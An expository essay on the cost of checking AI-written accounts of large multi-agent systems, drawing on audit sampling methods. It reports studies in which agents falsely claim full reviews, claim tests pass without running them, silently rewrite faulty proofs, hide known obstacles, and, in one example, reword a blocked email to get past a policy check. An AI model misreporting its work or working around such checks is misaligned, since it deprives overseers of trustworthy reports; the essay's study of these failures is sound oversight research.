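# How the cost of checking AI accounts of large agent systems grows with their size

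## The actions, the record and the account

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that works on a task by acting on other software. It edits files, runs commands, queries databases, sends messages and makes payments. A large agent system runs many agents at once, some assigning work and others doing it. People cannot follow every step as it happens, so they read a summary afterwards, which an AI usually writes.

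Anyone who wants to rely on such a summary needs to know whether its statements are true and whether it leaves out anything that matters. A checker can often test a statement with a random sample of fixed size, however many steps lie behind it, but the work of searching for omissions can grow in proportion to the length of the log.

Large systems of this kind already exist. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes how Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, had thousands of agents write most of a web browser. Over one week the agents made 10 million tool calls (requests by a model to run a command, read a file or use another program). They peaked at about 1,000 saved code changes an hour and needed no human intervention once started.

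The running example is a somewhat busier company, with 10,000 agents that maintain its software, answer its customers and pay its suppliers. In one day they take 10 million actions, about 1,000 each. The next morning a manager opens a single AI-written report that contains 40 claims about the day, or one for every 250,000 actions. If a person needs five minutes to check an action, checking them all would take about 833,000 hours, or 417 working years of 2,000 hours each.

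### Losses between the work and the summary

An action is one recorded step by an agent, such as a file edit, a command, a message or a payment. The record is the stored log of actions, and a transcript is the part of the record that covers one run of one agent. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts. The account is the AI-written summary or report that people read in place of the record. Some information about what the agents did is lost when the record is made, and more is lost when the account is written from it.

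The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) finds recording software in use both inside the environment where an agent runs and at its outer boundary, where the agent's requests go out to other systems. Each location probably has its own gaps. A recorder at the boundary captures a payment request but misses the exchange between two agents that led to it. A recorder inside the environment captures that exchange but is subject to any faults the environment has.

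A recorder may log a step but keep too little detail about it. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish the share of relevant actions that appear in the record from the share of necessary details kept for each recorded action. Their example is a database call that is logged without the query or the data that came back. The call counts as recorded, but nobody can tell afterwards which customers' details the agent read. They add that existing tools often miss retries, approvals and handoffs from one agent to another.

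Some steps are never recorded, or their entries are later lost. *AgentMark* (2026), a paper on watermarking the behaviour of agents, lists incomplete logging, failed executions and deletion by the platform as causes. It models them with a single erasure rate, ρ, so that about (1 − ρ)T of T steps remain visible. A single rate gives a sense of scale, but it is crude. Real gaps probably cluster around crashes, which a checker would most want to see. If ρ is 1%, the 10 million recorded actions in the example stand for about 10.1 million steps, and a person who spent all 417 years on the record would find no entry for some 101,000 of them.

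A log can also lack information that nobody designed it to hold. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a sent message. The tool history records that the message was sent, but it may omit the user request that authorised the recipient, the company policy that allowed the message, and any sign of whether private data went out with it. Such a log can be complete for a developer who wants to reproduce a bug, but not for a manager who wants to know whether the message should have been sent. Keeping everything creates a privacy risk, because the log would then be full of credentials, private records and workers' activity.

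The account is meant to leave out far more than the record does. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared the logs of several thousand real coding sessions with the closing messages in which the agents described their own work. The median session had 59 actions and the median message had four claims. They point out that a message referring to every action would be as long as the log.

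That is one agent summarising one session. In a large system, summaries build on other summaries. In the Cursor system, Lin explains, a worker agent that finishes its task writes a single handoff note to the planning agent that requested it, describing what it did and any concerns or deviations. Planners can give part of their job to subplanners, who also pass notes upwards. Agents also summarise their own history when it outgrows their context limit, the amount of text a model can work with at one time. An account of the whole project, written at the top, would therefore rest on several layers of earlier accounts. If a worker doesn't mention a deleted file in its note, neither the planner nor anyone above it has much reason to look for it.

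### Accuracy, completeness and materiality

A claim is one statement in the account that can be true or false, for instance "the agents paid 212 supplier invoices". If they paid 209, the claim is false, and a false claim is called a commission error. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand, the agent ended by claiming "All tests pass", although it had only searched through the test files and had never run a test.

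An omission is a material event that the account leaves out. An event is material if knowing about it would change what the reader concludes or does. For example, if one of the 10,000 agents deleted the only backup of the customer database during the night and none of the 40 claims touches on it, the deletion is an omission.

An account is accurate if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing material. A report that gives the right number of invoices but doesn't mention the backup is accurate but incomplete. Most managers would prefer a complete but slightly inaccurate report, with a full paragraph on the backup but 212 invoices instead of 209.

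Financial auditors have long used the same distinction. *AS 1105* is an auditing standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator that oversees the auditors of public companies. Under this standard, a company that presents its financial statements asserts, among other things, that the recorded transactions took place ("occurrence") and that the statements include every transaction that belongs in them ("completeness"). It may make these assertions explicitly or implicitly. Under the standard, the relevance of a piece of evidence also depends partly on whether the auditor designed the test to find overstatement or understatement.

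Most of the difficulty is in deciding which omissions are "material". A summary that covers 10 million actions in forty claims has to leave out nearly all the detail, and the manager doesn't need to know, for example, that an agent listed the contents of a folder. An omission therefore counts as an error only if it is material.

The IASB (2018), which sets international accounting standards, counts information as material when leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Including "obscuring" is useful when, for example, the manager's report has only the line "routine storage clean-up" to cover the lost backup. That line may be true, but it leaves out the fact that would have made the manager act, so it makes sense to count this as an omission too.

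A small item can be material. The PCAOB's *AS 2810* gives the example of an illegal payment of an otherwise immaterial amount that becomes material because it could bring a large liability. The same standard cites the US Supreme Court's test, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would have viewed it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. Under that test, the same fact can be material to one reader and immaterial to another who already knows it.

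A group of actions can be material even when no single action in it is. Cursor's agents kept interfering with each other, and according to the logs, many of them were running the same command, which restores files to an earlier state, at the same moment. One such command would not be worth reporting. A checker who examined the commands one at a time would have found each in order and missed the problem.

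Whether a fact is material depends on the reader, the decision at hand and what else has happened, and no one has a list of the day's material facts until someone has looked for them. With such a list, checking for omissions would only require comparing it with the account.

Careful readers can disagree widely about what mattered in a run. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), graduate students in computer science read the complete histories of failed agent runs and picked the step at the root of each failure. When two students worked on the same run, they chose the same step in only 40.3% of pairs, and in 38.1% their choices were more than 20 steps apart. These figures do not transfer directly to deciding what a manager should hear about, since two students who disagree about the root cause might both put both steps on the manager's list. In one respect, though, the students had the easier task, because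 they knew that something had gone wrong, while a person searching a day's record for omissions does not know whether there are any.

People seem to agree more when they are given a particular step to judge. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three experienced annotators rated errors that an AI had already flagged in agent runs. On the batch that all three rated, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.78. The tasks and measures differ too much for a strict comparison, but the contrast fits the general pattern that judging an item someone has already picked out is easier than deciding which items to pick out.

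### The cost of one check

Checking everything would take 417 years, so a checker has to be selective. A spot check covers a few items that the checker picks by judgement or convenience. Much human oversight of coding agents seems to work this way. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews with seventeen developers who described spot-checking and using rules of thumb instead of full review. In random sampling, the checker picks items by chance from a list of all the items, so the result supports an estimate about the items nobody looked at. PCAOB rules do not let auditors project results from hand-picked items onto the rest. Drill-down means following a statement in the account to the lower-level summaries and actions beneath it. For example, the manager might open the claim about invoices, then the notes from the payment agents, then the payments themselves.

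Whichever method the checker uses, the bill has the same form:

cost of checking = number of items checked × cost of one check

An item can be an action or a claim. At five minutes each, the 40 claims in the manager's report take a morning to check only if a single lookup can settle each one. Checking the claim "The agents paid 212 supplier invoices" takes 212 lookups, plus a search for any other invoices they paid.

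Most log entries take seconds to read. The rest of the five minutes per action is spent finding out whether the action was acceptable. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that queries customer records and then sends an email. The record shows the auditor both actions but not what happened between them. The agent first tried to send a different email, which a policy check blocked. It then changed the content and tried again, and a human approved the second attempt. The auditor needs this history to tell an ordinary email from one that got around a rule, and getting it means reading backwards from the email through the transcript, and perhaps through the transcripts of other agents that contributed to it.

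Measured times are consistent with the figure of five minutes a step. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), people with software engineering experience went through agent runs in sequence and marked the errors. A first pass took 30 minutes for a run that answered a research question from the web and 40 minutes for a run that tried to fix a software bug. Repeated verification brought the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes. The research runs averaged 8 steps and the bug-fixing runs 33, so checking took between about one minute a step (bug fixes, first pass only) and about 13 (research, with all the verification). The annotators did not check anything outside the log, such as the web pages an agent had consulted, which would have taken more time.

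The longer runs may have taken less effort per step partly because of the type of work, but we would also expect this if a reader only has to learn a run's context once, however many steps it has. Someone who reads one agent's run from start to finish learns one context, while someone who samples 300 single actions from 300 different agents has to learn 300. In the running example, each of those actions sits in a transcript with about a thousand others, so five minutes per action could be too low an estimate.

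Checking a run can still be slow when reviewers judge only selected parts of it. The annotators in the study by Pisupati and colleagues judged only the steps that an AI had flagged, with the full run on screen for context, and still took about 20 minutes for a customer-service run and 30 for a data-analysis run. *SearchAuditor* (2026), which studies agents that search for information over many steps, reports that a failed run averages 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens (fragments of words), and calls unguided reading from end to end "prohibitively slow". Its annotators also started from passages that an AI had picked out.

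*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) puts the time to review a spoken customer-service conversation at 24 to 36 minutes, or 10 to 15 cases in a six-hour working day. Checking can take longer than the work itself. Pisupati and colleagues note that annotators need about two hours to check an agent's attempt at fixing a bug that an experienced engineer would be expected to fix in one hour.

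Checking every action in the company's day would take a person 83 working years at one minute an action, and more than a thousand at 13 minutes, so the exact time per check hardly affects whether people can check everything. They can check a day like that only if they look at a tiny part of it, or if something other than a person does most of the reading.

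## How much agents' accounts of their own work leave out or misstate

If agents' accounts were nearly always accurate and complete, the manager could check very little and still be safe. Several recent studies have compared such accounts with the record of the work. In each study, one agent, sometimes with a few helpers, described one piece of work.

### Reviews that skipped files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, five tasks in which an agent reviews a collection of files and writes a one-page brief. The collections range from 100 source files of a billing service, for a security audit, to 519 documents about a software team's backlog. The largest collection fills 76% of the smallest context limit among the study's eight proprietary models, so lack of room does not explain skipped files. The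 prompts ask the agent to report how it scoped its review.

The researchers ran each of the twelve models 20 times on each task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. To keep conditions realistic, they ran the proprietary models in their makers' own command-line tools, such as Claude Code and Codex. They ran the four open-weight models in Claude Code.

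The researchers measured coverage from what the agent's tools returned, not from what the agent wrote about it. Before the runs, they listed every line of text that occurs in only one file of a collection. If a tool call by the agent or one of its subagents returned such a line, they counted that file as touched. A file name in a folder listing did not count, but one such line from a keyword search did. An agent could therefore read one line of a long file and get credit for the whole file.

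Even by this generous test, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's final message and report with the list of untouched files and sorted the incomplete runs by what the agent had disclosed. The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each collection, such as a backup job that reports success when it has failed, and a second AI judge assessed whether the agent reported them.

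| Outcome of the run | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and disclosed it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched without mentioning it | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched but claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

In 52.8% of the 774 incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. In total, 80.4% would mislead a reader, ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

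The split between false claims and omissions may matter more to a checker than the total number of misleading reports. Claude Opus 5 produced 36 misleading reports, all of which falsely claimed full coverage. Grok-4.6 produced 62, of which 54 only left out the gap. A checker who tested every statement about coverage could in principle catch all of Opus's misleading reports but only eight of Grok's. The split depends on the AI judge's reading of each report, whereas the 67.9% comes from counting lines.

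Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Agents that disclosed a gap had the highest miss rate, but they had warned their readers. Disclosure was more common in the review of mathematical proofs, where defects were harder to detect, so the differences between the table's rows partly reflect different mixes of tasks.

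Most missed defects were in text that the agent had not fully read. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the evidence for them, and 1.8% otherwise.

But reading the evidence didn't always help. When the researchers gave a model a single file with a faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off, some runs approved it. In their reports, these runs replaced the faulty step with the correct textbook version without marking the change, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. Someone checking the restated proof would miss the mistake, because it is only in the original file.

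Splitting the work between agents might help, since each would have fewer files to read. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six models in 1,200 further runs. In half, they told the agent to hand substantial parts of the review to subagents, and in the other half they forbade this. Delegation raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600.

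But agents disclosed the gap in only about 12 of those 195 incomplete reviews, compared with about 66 of the 342 when they worked alone. Delegation still produced fewer misleading reports overall (30.5% of runs against 46%). The drop in disclosure came from the Claude models. The GPT models misled in more than 90% of their incomplete reviews under both conditions. One possible reason for the drop is that a lead agent sees only its subagents' notes, not which files they skipped. That would be the normal situation in the running example, where 10,000 agents pass work to one another.

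Training has not yet solved the problem. OpenAI tried to reduce such false claims by giving a model impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in the benchmark, released after that work, were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

These percentages don't apply to agents' work in general. The researchers chose large collections with evidence spread over many files, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus models, which may have biased the results against those models.

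### One action in eleven

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied ordinary use. Their 5,851 sessions, with 355,942 tool calls, come from developers who were working in their own code. They used a small Claude model to split each agent's closing message into claims, and then tried to match each claim to an action in the log. Text-matching rules settled 45% of the claims, and the model judged most of the rest. For a log L and a report R, they define omission as

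Om(L, R) = 1 − |{a ∈ L : some claim in R matches a}| / |L|

Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the agent's closing message refers to. It averaged 0.906 over 5,115 sessions, so a closing message referred to 9.4% of the agent's logged actions on average.

This figure covers every omission, material or not. The formula gives reading a configuration file the same weight as deleting a directory. The sessions contained 1,148 hard-to-undo commands, such as recursive deletions and forced overwrites of shared code. These made up only 0.3% of all actions, so the omission score would be almost the same whether agents reported all of them or none.

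The score also depends heavily on message length, because each claim can match at most one action. A claim like "modified 39 files" gets credit for only one edit. With four claims and 59 actions, the medians in this study, even a perfect message would score at least 1 − 4/59, or 0.93. The median score was 0.949, so most of the measured omission comes from the messages being short. The manager's report has 40 claims for 10 million actions, so its score could not fall below 0.999996 however well the AI wrote it.

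A more useful measure would replace L with M, the set of material actions, though someone would first have to identify them. If the day had five material actions and the report covered four, omission would be 0.2.

In a reconstruction test, the researchers also gave a model only the closing message and asked it to list the types of action the message implied, such as reading, writing or running a command. They scored the list against the log using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how much of the list is right with how much of the log it recovers. The average score was 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

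A short list of actions also scores low, even if every action on it is correct. Four correct actions out of 59 get 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13, and the median was 0.143. The researchers also told the model not to add steps that a competent agent would plausibly have taken. A developer who reads "fixed the parser" will assume that the agent opened the file first, so the test probably understates what a real reader can work out.

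In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions, too small a difference for a checker to use as a warning.

Comparing agents' plans with their reports gives a better idea of which facts the reports leave out. Agents often state a plan before they act, and on average they abandoned 27.7% of the planned steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan, the log and the closing message to sequences of action types and measured whether the message fitted the plan or the log better. When the agent had followed its plan exactly, the message tended to fit the log better. The further the agent had strayed, the more the message resembled the plan (a rank correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions). The measure is coarse, with six action types and about four claims per message. If the pattern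 holds, though, the closing message is a poor source for a manager who approved the plan and mainly needs to know where the agents departed from it.

It is harder to say how many of the claims were false. The researchers had their AI checker decide whether anything in the log supported each claim, and it found no support for 35.3% of them. They then reviewed 99 of the claims it had judged by hand, without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with it on only 55. Cohen's kappa, which uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.185, not far above chance.

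When the AI checker and the hand check disagreed, the AI checker was usually too lenient. It passed 37 of the 63 claims that the hand check found unsupported and rejected seven of the 36 that the hand check found supported. The researchers therefore treat 35.3% as a lower bound and draw no conclusions from it. Their omission figure is more reliable, because a lenient checker matches too many actions and so understates omission.

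The 63 out of 99 does not estimate the rate for all claims either, because the researchers drew the 99 from claims that their simple rules could not settle and balanced the sample across the AI checker's verdicts. An unsupported claim may still be true. For example, one agent reported adding 62 new tests, and the log shows a handful of file writes and a commit, which are not enough to confirm or refute the number.

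### Summaries of phone calls

Summaries of conversations show similar gaps. In *Spot the BlindSpots*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2025) had 20 models summarise the same 2,500 real contact-centre calls. They labelled each turn of the call, and each statement in the summary, along 15 dimensions such as topic, speaker, sentiment and the action the human agent was taking. A language model did much of the labelling and matched human labels 93.7% of the time. The paper defines coverage as the share of the call's labels that also appear in its summary.

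Average coverage was 80.7%, but it varied by dimension. Nearly every summary represented both speakers (98.1%). Coverage was 67.5% for the agent's actions and 53.7% for types of named entity, such as a case number or a callback number. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest entity coverage, at 71.0%.

These figures count kinds of detail, so a summary that includes one of a customer's three case numbers has complete coverage for case numbers. The share of individual details that the summaries left out could therefore be well above the 46% that the entity figure suggests.

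Across all 20 models, summaries also over-represented negative sentiment and the early part of the call, and under-represented instructions and attempts to build rapport. They often changed the order of events too. If a summary puts a customer's frustration after the agent's proposed solution, the solution looks like the cause, even when every statement is true. A manager who asked a different model for a second summary would probably find many of the same gaps.

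When the researchers warned nine of the models about these tendencies in the prompt, average coverage rose by 3.6 percentage points and most of the summaries became longer. An AI judge of overall quality rated the fuller summaries slightly lower, which fits AI judges' wider weakness at noticing omissions.

The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but the amount of compression is a harder problem. The calls were about 24 times as long as their summaries, and the models that compressed more tended to cover less. In the running example, if each action took only ten tokens to log and the manager's report were 2,000 tokens long, the record would be 50,000 times as long as the report.

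### Obstacles that agents knew about

A summary has to leave out detail, but an agent's failure to finish its task is nearly always important enough to include. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". According to the card's overview, as relayed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the two new models performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports the increase in two tests and gives a missing file as an example of an obstacle. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

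These tests compare models, and the rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower. But GPT-6.2 came out in November 2026, so this kind of omission has not disappeared as models have become more capable. Smyth and colleagues also found that, within each model family, more capable models were about as likely as the others to hide an incomplete review.

### From one agent to ten thousand

In OverclaimBench, 622 of the 1,140 runs ended in a misleading report. At that rate, the company's 10,000 agents would write about 5,500 misleading notes a day. This figure is only an illustration. Most of the company's tasks are unlike a review of several hundred files, and agents may describe a supplier payment far more reliably than such a review.

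Summaries of summaries add losses that none of these studies measured. Suppose a worker agent's note includes a given material fact 90% of the time, and a subplanner, a planner and the writer of the final account each pass it on 90% of the time. If the four steps are independent, the fact reaches the manager about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Real systems could do better, because a planner can ask a worker for more detail, or worse, if every layer runs on the same model and drops the same kinds of fact.

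Some material events, such as the clash between Cursor's agents over restored files, fall outside the scope of any single agent's report. A study that compares one report with one transcript therefore can't detect that they are missing.

Unlike the manager, Smyth and colleagues also knew which files the agents had to read and which defects were in them, because they had set the tasks and planted the defects. The company can measure its own agents with little work by checking the claims in a random sample of their notes against the transcripts.

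## Checking stated claims by random sampling

One of the 40 claims in the manager's report is that the agents closed at least 99% of the day's 412,000 customer tickets correctly. A ticket is the file on one customer's request, and an agent closes it when it considers the request dealt with. Checking every ticket, at five minutes each, would take about 34,000 hours, or 17 working years. Testing the claim with a random sample can take about three days.

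### One claim, step by step

The checker starts with a sampling frame, the list of items to draw from, which here is the list of tickets closed that day. It should come straight from the ticketing system, because a list prepared by the author of the account could leave out awkward tickets. If it has 398,000 entries instead of 412,000, the claim is already in doubt. The sample can't include requests that nobody logged, so the result doesn't cover them.

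Next, the checker decides what counts as an error. "Closed correctly" could mean that the customer got the right answer, or only that the agent followed the procedure. AUASB's *ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2009), an Australian standard that has since been replaced, calls for a clear understanding of what counts as an error when the auditor designs the sample. Its example is a payment posted to the wrong customer's account. This doesn't change the total that customers owe, so it may not count as an error in a test of that total, though it may matter a great deal when the auditor assesses the risk of fraud. Similarly, a ticket filed under the wrong department is an error if the claim is about routing, but not if it is about whether customers got help. A checker who decides later can usually define an error so that borderline tickets pass.

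The checker then numbers the tickets and has a computer pick 299 at random. It is best to do this after the report is final, so that no agent can take special care over the sampled tickets.

Some of the 299 tickets may be impossible to judge, for instance because part of the transcript is missing. The AUASB allows a replacement only when the test does not apply to the item, such as a properly voided cheque in a test of payment approvals. If the documents are lost and no other test is suitable, the item counts as an error. This rule is especially important for agents' records because gaps probably cluster around crashes, so replacing the affected tickets would remove some of those most likely to contain errors.

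Suppose that all 299 tickets turn out to be correct. If the true error rate is p, a randomly drawn ticket is correct with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The checker picks a tolerable rate, the highest error rate they are willing to leave undetected, and wants a clean sample to be unlikely if the true rate is that high:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ risk, so n ≥ ln(risk) / ln(1 − p)

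Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the risk is the chance of passing a claim whose true error rate equals the tolerable rate. A risk of 5% is usually called 95% confidence. With that risk and a tolerable rate of 1%, the formula gives 298.07, which rounds up to 299.

| Tolerable rate | Wrong tickets this would allow among 412,000 | Tickets to check, if none is wrong | Time at five minutes each |
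|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20,600 | 59 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 4,120 | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 412 | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | 41 | 29,956 | 2,496 hours |

Making the tolerable rate ten times lower requires a sample ten times larger. Raising the confidence increases the sample much less. At a 1% tolerable rate, going from 95% to 99% confidence increases it from 299 to 459 tickets.

If 1% or more of the tickets were wrong, a sample of 299 would come out clean at most one time in twenty. A clean sample does not give the claim a 95% chance of being true, because that chance also depends on how believable the claim was before the check.

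The rule of three simplifies the arithmetic. If a sample of n items contains no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. This follows because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, call the rule "very accurate for large n". They also note that the standard formula for confidence bounds fails when a sample contains no errors, because it gives an estimate of zero, plus or minus zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a complication can only rule out complication rates above about 6%.

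### Why the number of tickets hardly matters

If 1% of tickets are wrong, each random draw has a 1% chance of landing on a wrong one, whether there are 412,000 tickets or 10 million. The total matters only because a checker never draws the same ticket twice, so each correct ticket drawn makes the next slightly more likely to be wrong. This effect is noticeable only when the sample is a large share of the total. For a tolerable error rate of 1% at 95% confidence, a checker needs 258 items out of 1,000, 294 out of 10,000, 298 out of 412,000 and 299 out of 10 million. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, lists the number of items as having "virtually no effect on sample size unless population is very small".

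This holds only if the checker sets the tolerable rate as a percentage. Suppose the company grows tenfold but still wants no more than 4,120 wrong tickets a day. The tolerable rate then falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the sample has to grow about tenfold too. For the same reason, sampling is a poor way to find rare events.

The checker also needs to draw the tickets independently of each other, because errors often come from a fault in one agent's instructions. Picking 30 agents at random and reading ten tickets from each would be quicker, since the checker would have fewer transcripts to get to know, but the result could be much weaker. In the extreme case, where each agent gets either all its tickets right or all of them wrong, the 300 tickets are worth only 30 independent draws, and finding no errors puts the error rate below about 10%, not 1%. Drawing single tickets at random from the whole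 list avoids this problem, however the errors cluster.

### When the sample contains errors

If one of the 299 tickets is wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 0.33%, and the upper limit at 95% confidence rises from 1% to about 1.6%. With two wrong tickets, the limit is about 2.1%. In both cases the sample no longer supports the claim, but it doesn't refute it. It would take seven or more errors to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 1%.

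If 0.5% of all tickets are wrong, the claim of 99% accuracy is true, but a sample of 299 will contain at least one error 78% of the time. Auditors call the risk of rejecting a true claim the risk of incorrect rejection, and the risk of passing a false one the risk of incorrect acceptance. Under AS 2315, incorrect rejection affects an audit's efficiency, because more work would ordinarily correct the mistake, while incorrect acceptance affects its effectiveness. A checker who wants about an 80% chance of passing the claim when the true error rate is 0.5%, and only a 5% chance of passing it when the rate is 1%, needs to sample about 2,000 tickets. The closer the true error rate is to the claimed limit, the more tickets the checker needs.

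After finding one error, a checker may want to extend the sample. A sample of 473 tickets would have been enough if the checker had planned from the start to allow one error. But stopping at 299 if the sample is clean, and extending to 473 only if it contains one error, gives a bad claim two chances to pass. At a true error rate of 1%, the claim would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Drawing another 299 tickets instead, and requiring all of them to be correct, lowers this to 5.7%. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed six large international audit firms, two of which allow a doubling like this when they test a company's controls. A third firm rarely extends its samples, because it expects to keep finding errors.

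Dismissing an error as a one-off is risky, because in a sample of 299 out of 412,000 each ticket represents about 1,378. The AUASB lets auditors treat an error as unrepresentative only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after extra work has made them highly certain. Practice seems to be looser. One firm in the survey prohibits setting errors aside this way, but another said that it happens less than half of the time, a much weaker limit than "extremely rare".

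Errors can also show where to look next. If three wrong tickets all came from agents with the same instructions, the checker can review every ticket handled under those instructions. If an agent closed unresolved tickets to meet a target, rather than because it misread a question, it may have done the same in other work.

### Choosing items by money or by possible harm

Giving every item the same chance of being sampled works for tickets of roughly equal importance, but not for payments, where one item can matter more than a thousand others. Suppose the agents also paid 30,000 refunds totaling $3 million, including one mistaken refund of $30,000. A simple random sample of 300 refunds has a 1% chance of containing it.

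In monetary-unit sampling, the checker draws dollars instead of refunds. The checker numbers the $3 million dollar by dollar, one refund after another, so each refund takes up as many numbers as its amount. The checker then picks one of the first 10,000 dollars at random, takes every 10,000th dollar after it, and checks the refunds those dollars belong to. A $40 refund has a 0.4% chance of being selected, and any refund of $10,000 or more is certain to be.

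If all the selected refunds are correct, the rule of three puts the total overpaid below about 3 × $10,000 = $30,000, or 1% of the money, at 95% confidence. If one of them should not have been paid at all, the limit rises to about $47,400. If only 40% of that refund was overpaid, it counts as 0.4 of an error, and the limit is about $37,000.

This method is good at finding payments that were too large but weak at finding those that were too small. A refund that should have been $5,000 but went out as $5 is very unlikely to be selected, and one that the agents should have paid but didn't has no dollars to select.

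Monetary-unit sampling is the main sampling method for testing transactions and balances at the six firms Christensen and colleagues surveyed. All six also require or encourage auditors to check every item larger than the total error they could tolerate. *Audit Sampling* (1992), a guide from the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, gives the example of a company that has bought $2 million of fixed assets, with five purchases making up $1.6 million. The auditor might check those five in full and then consider whether to sample the other 400 purchases.

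The same idea works for actions that have no price, if the checker weights each type of action by the harm it could do. If hard-to-undo commands are as common as in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's coding sessions (0.3% of actions), the company's day includes 30,000 of them. A simple random sample of 300 actions would contain about one. If each hard-to-undo action has a weight of 1,000 and every other action a weight of 1, a weighted sample of 300 would contain about 225.

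If the simple sample contains no errors, up to 100,000 actions could still be wrong, including all 30,000 of the hard-to-undo ones. If the weighted sample contains no errors, wrong actions could still make up as much as 1% of the total weight, which is about 400 hard-to-undo actions, 400,000 ordinary ones, or some mixture.

The weights are a matter of judgement, though. Payments can be weighted by their amount, but someone has to decide that a deletion is 1,000 times as serious as a file edit, usually from the type of command alone. If an apparently harmless command wiped a customer's data, it would have a weight of 1 and almost no chance of selection.

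### The cost of checking forty claims

If the checker tests each of the 40 claims at 95% confidence, each false claim has up to a 5% chance of passing. If all 40 were false, each with an error rate right at its limit, the checker would pass about two of them on average and would pass at least one 87% of the time.

A manager who wants 95% confidence in the report as a whole can divide the 5% risk among the claims, so that each gets 0.125%:

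n = ln(0.05/40) / ln(0.99) = 665.1, or 666 items per claim

This works even if the claims' errors are related, because the chance that at least one false claim passes is at most the sum of the separate chances. The total is 26,640 items, which would take 2,220 hours at five minutes each, a little over one working year. Testing each claim separately at 95% confidence would take 11,960 items and about half a year. The number of items per claim grows slowly with the number of claims, and would be 895 with 400 claims.

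Whether the manager needs this extra protection depends on how they use the report. If each claim informs a separate decision, a 5% risk per claim may be fine. If one decision depends on all 40 claims being true, it is worth dividing the risk among them.

One sample can serve several claims if they are about the same items. The report may also claim that agents answered at least 99% of tickets within an hour, and that at least 99% of replies disclosed nothing about other customers. The checker can test all three claims on the same 666 tickets, and a second or third question about a ticket takes much less time than the first because the checker already knows the case. Auditors call a sample that serves two tests a dual-purpose sample. Under AS 2315, its size is the larger of the two sizes the tests would need separately, and the auditor evaluates the two kinds of error separately. If 12 of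 the 40 claims are about tickets, the checker needs 29 samples (19,314 items) instead of 40.

Drawing one big sample from all 10 million actions to check every claim doesn't help, because a claim about refunds needs 666 refunds and most of the sampled actions would have nothing to do with refunds.

Some claims, such as the one about the 212 supplier invoices, need a full count because they are not about rates. No sample can confirm that the agents closed every ticket correctly. A sample of 299 tickets with no errors supports only the weaker claim that they closed at least 99% correctly.

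### Errors that the checker misses

These formulas assume that the checker recognises every error in the sample. AS 2315 distinguishes sampling risk from nonsampling risk. Sampling risk is the chance that the sample leads the auditor to a different conclusion than the same test applied to every item would, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk covers all other causes of a wrong conclusion, such as choosing the wrong test or failing to recognise an error in a document, and it remains even if the auditor examines every item.

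If a checker recognises only a share s of the errors, a true error rate of p looks like s × p, and the sample has to be larger:

n = ln(risk) / ln(1 − s × p)

For a tolerable error rate of 1%, a checker who catches 80% of errors needs 373 tickets instead of 299, and one who catches half needs 598. The lenient AI checker in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study caught only about 41% of the unsupported claims, and a ticket checker that caught the same share of errors would need 725 tickets.

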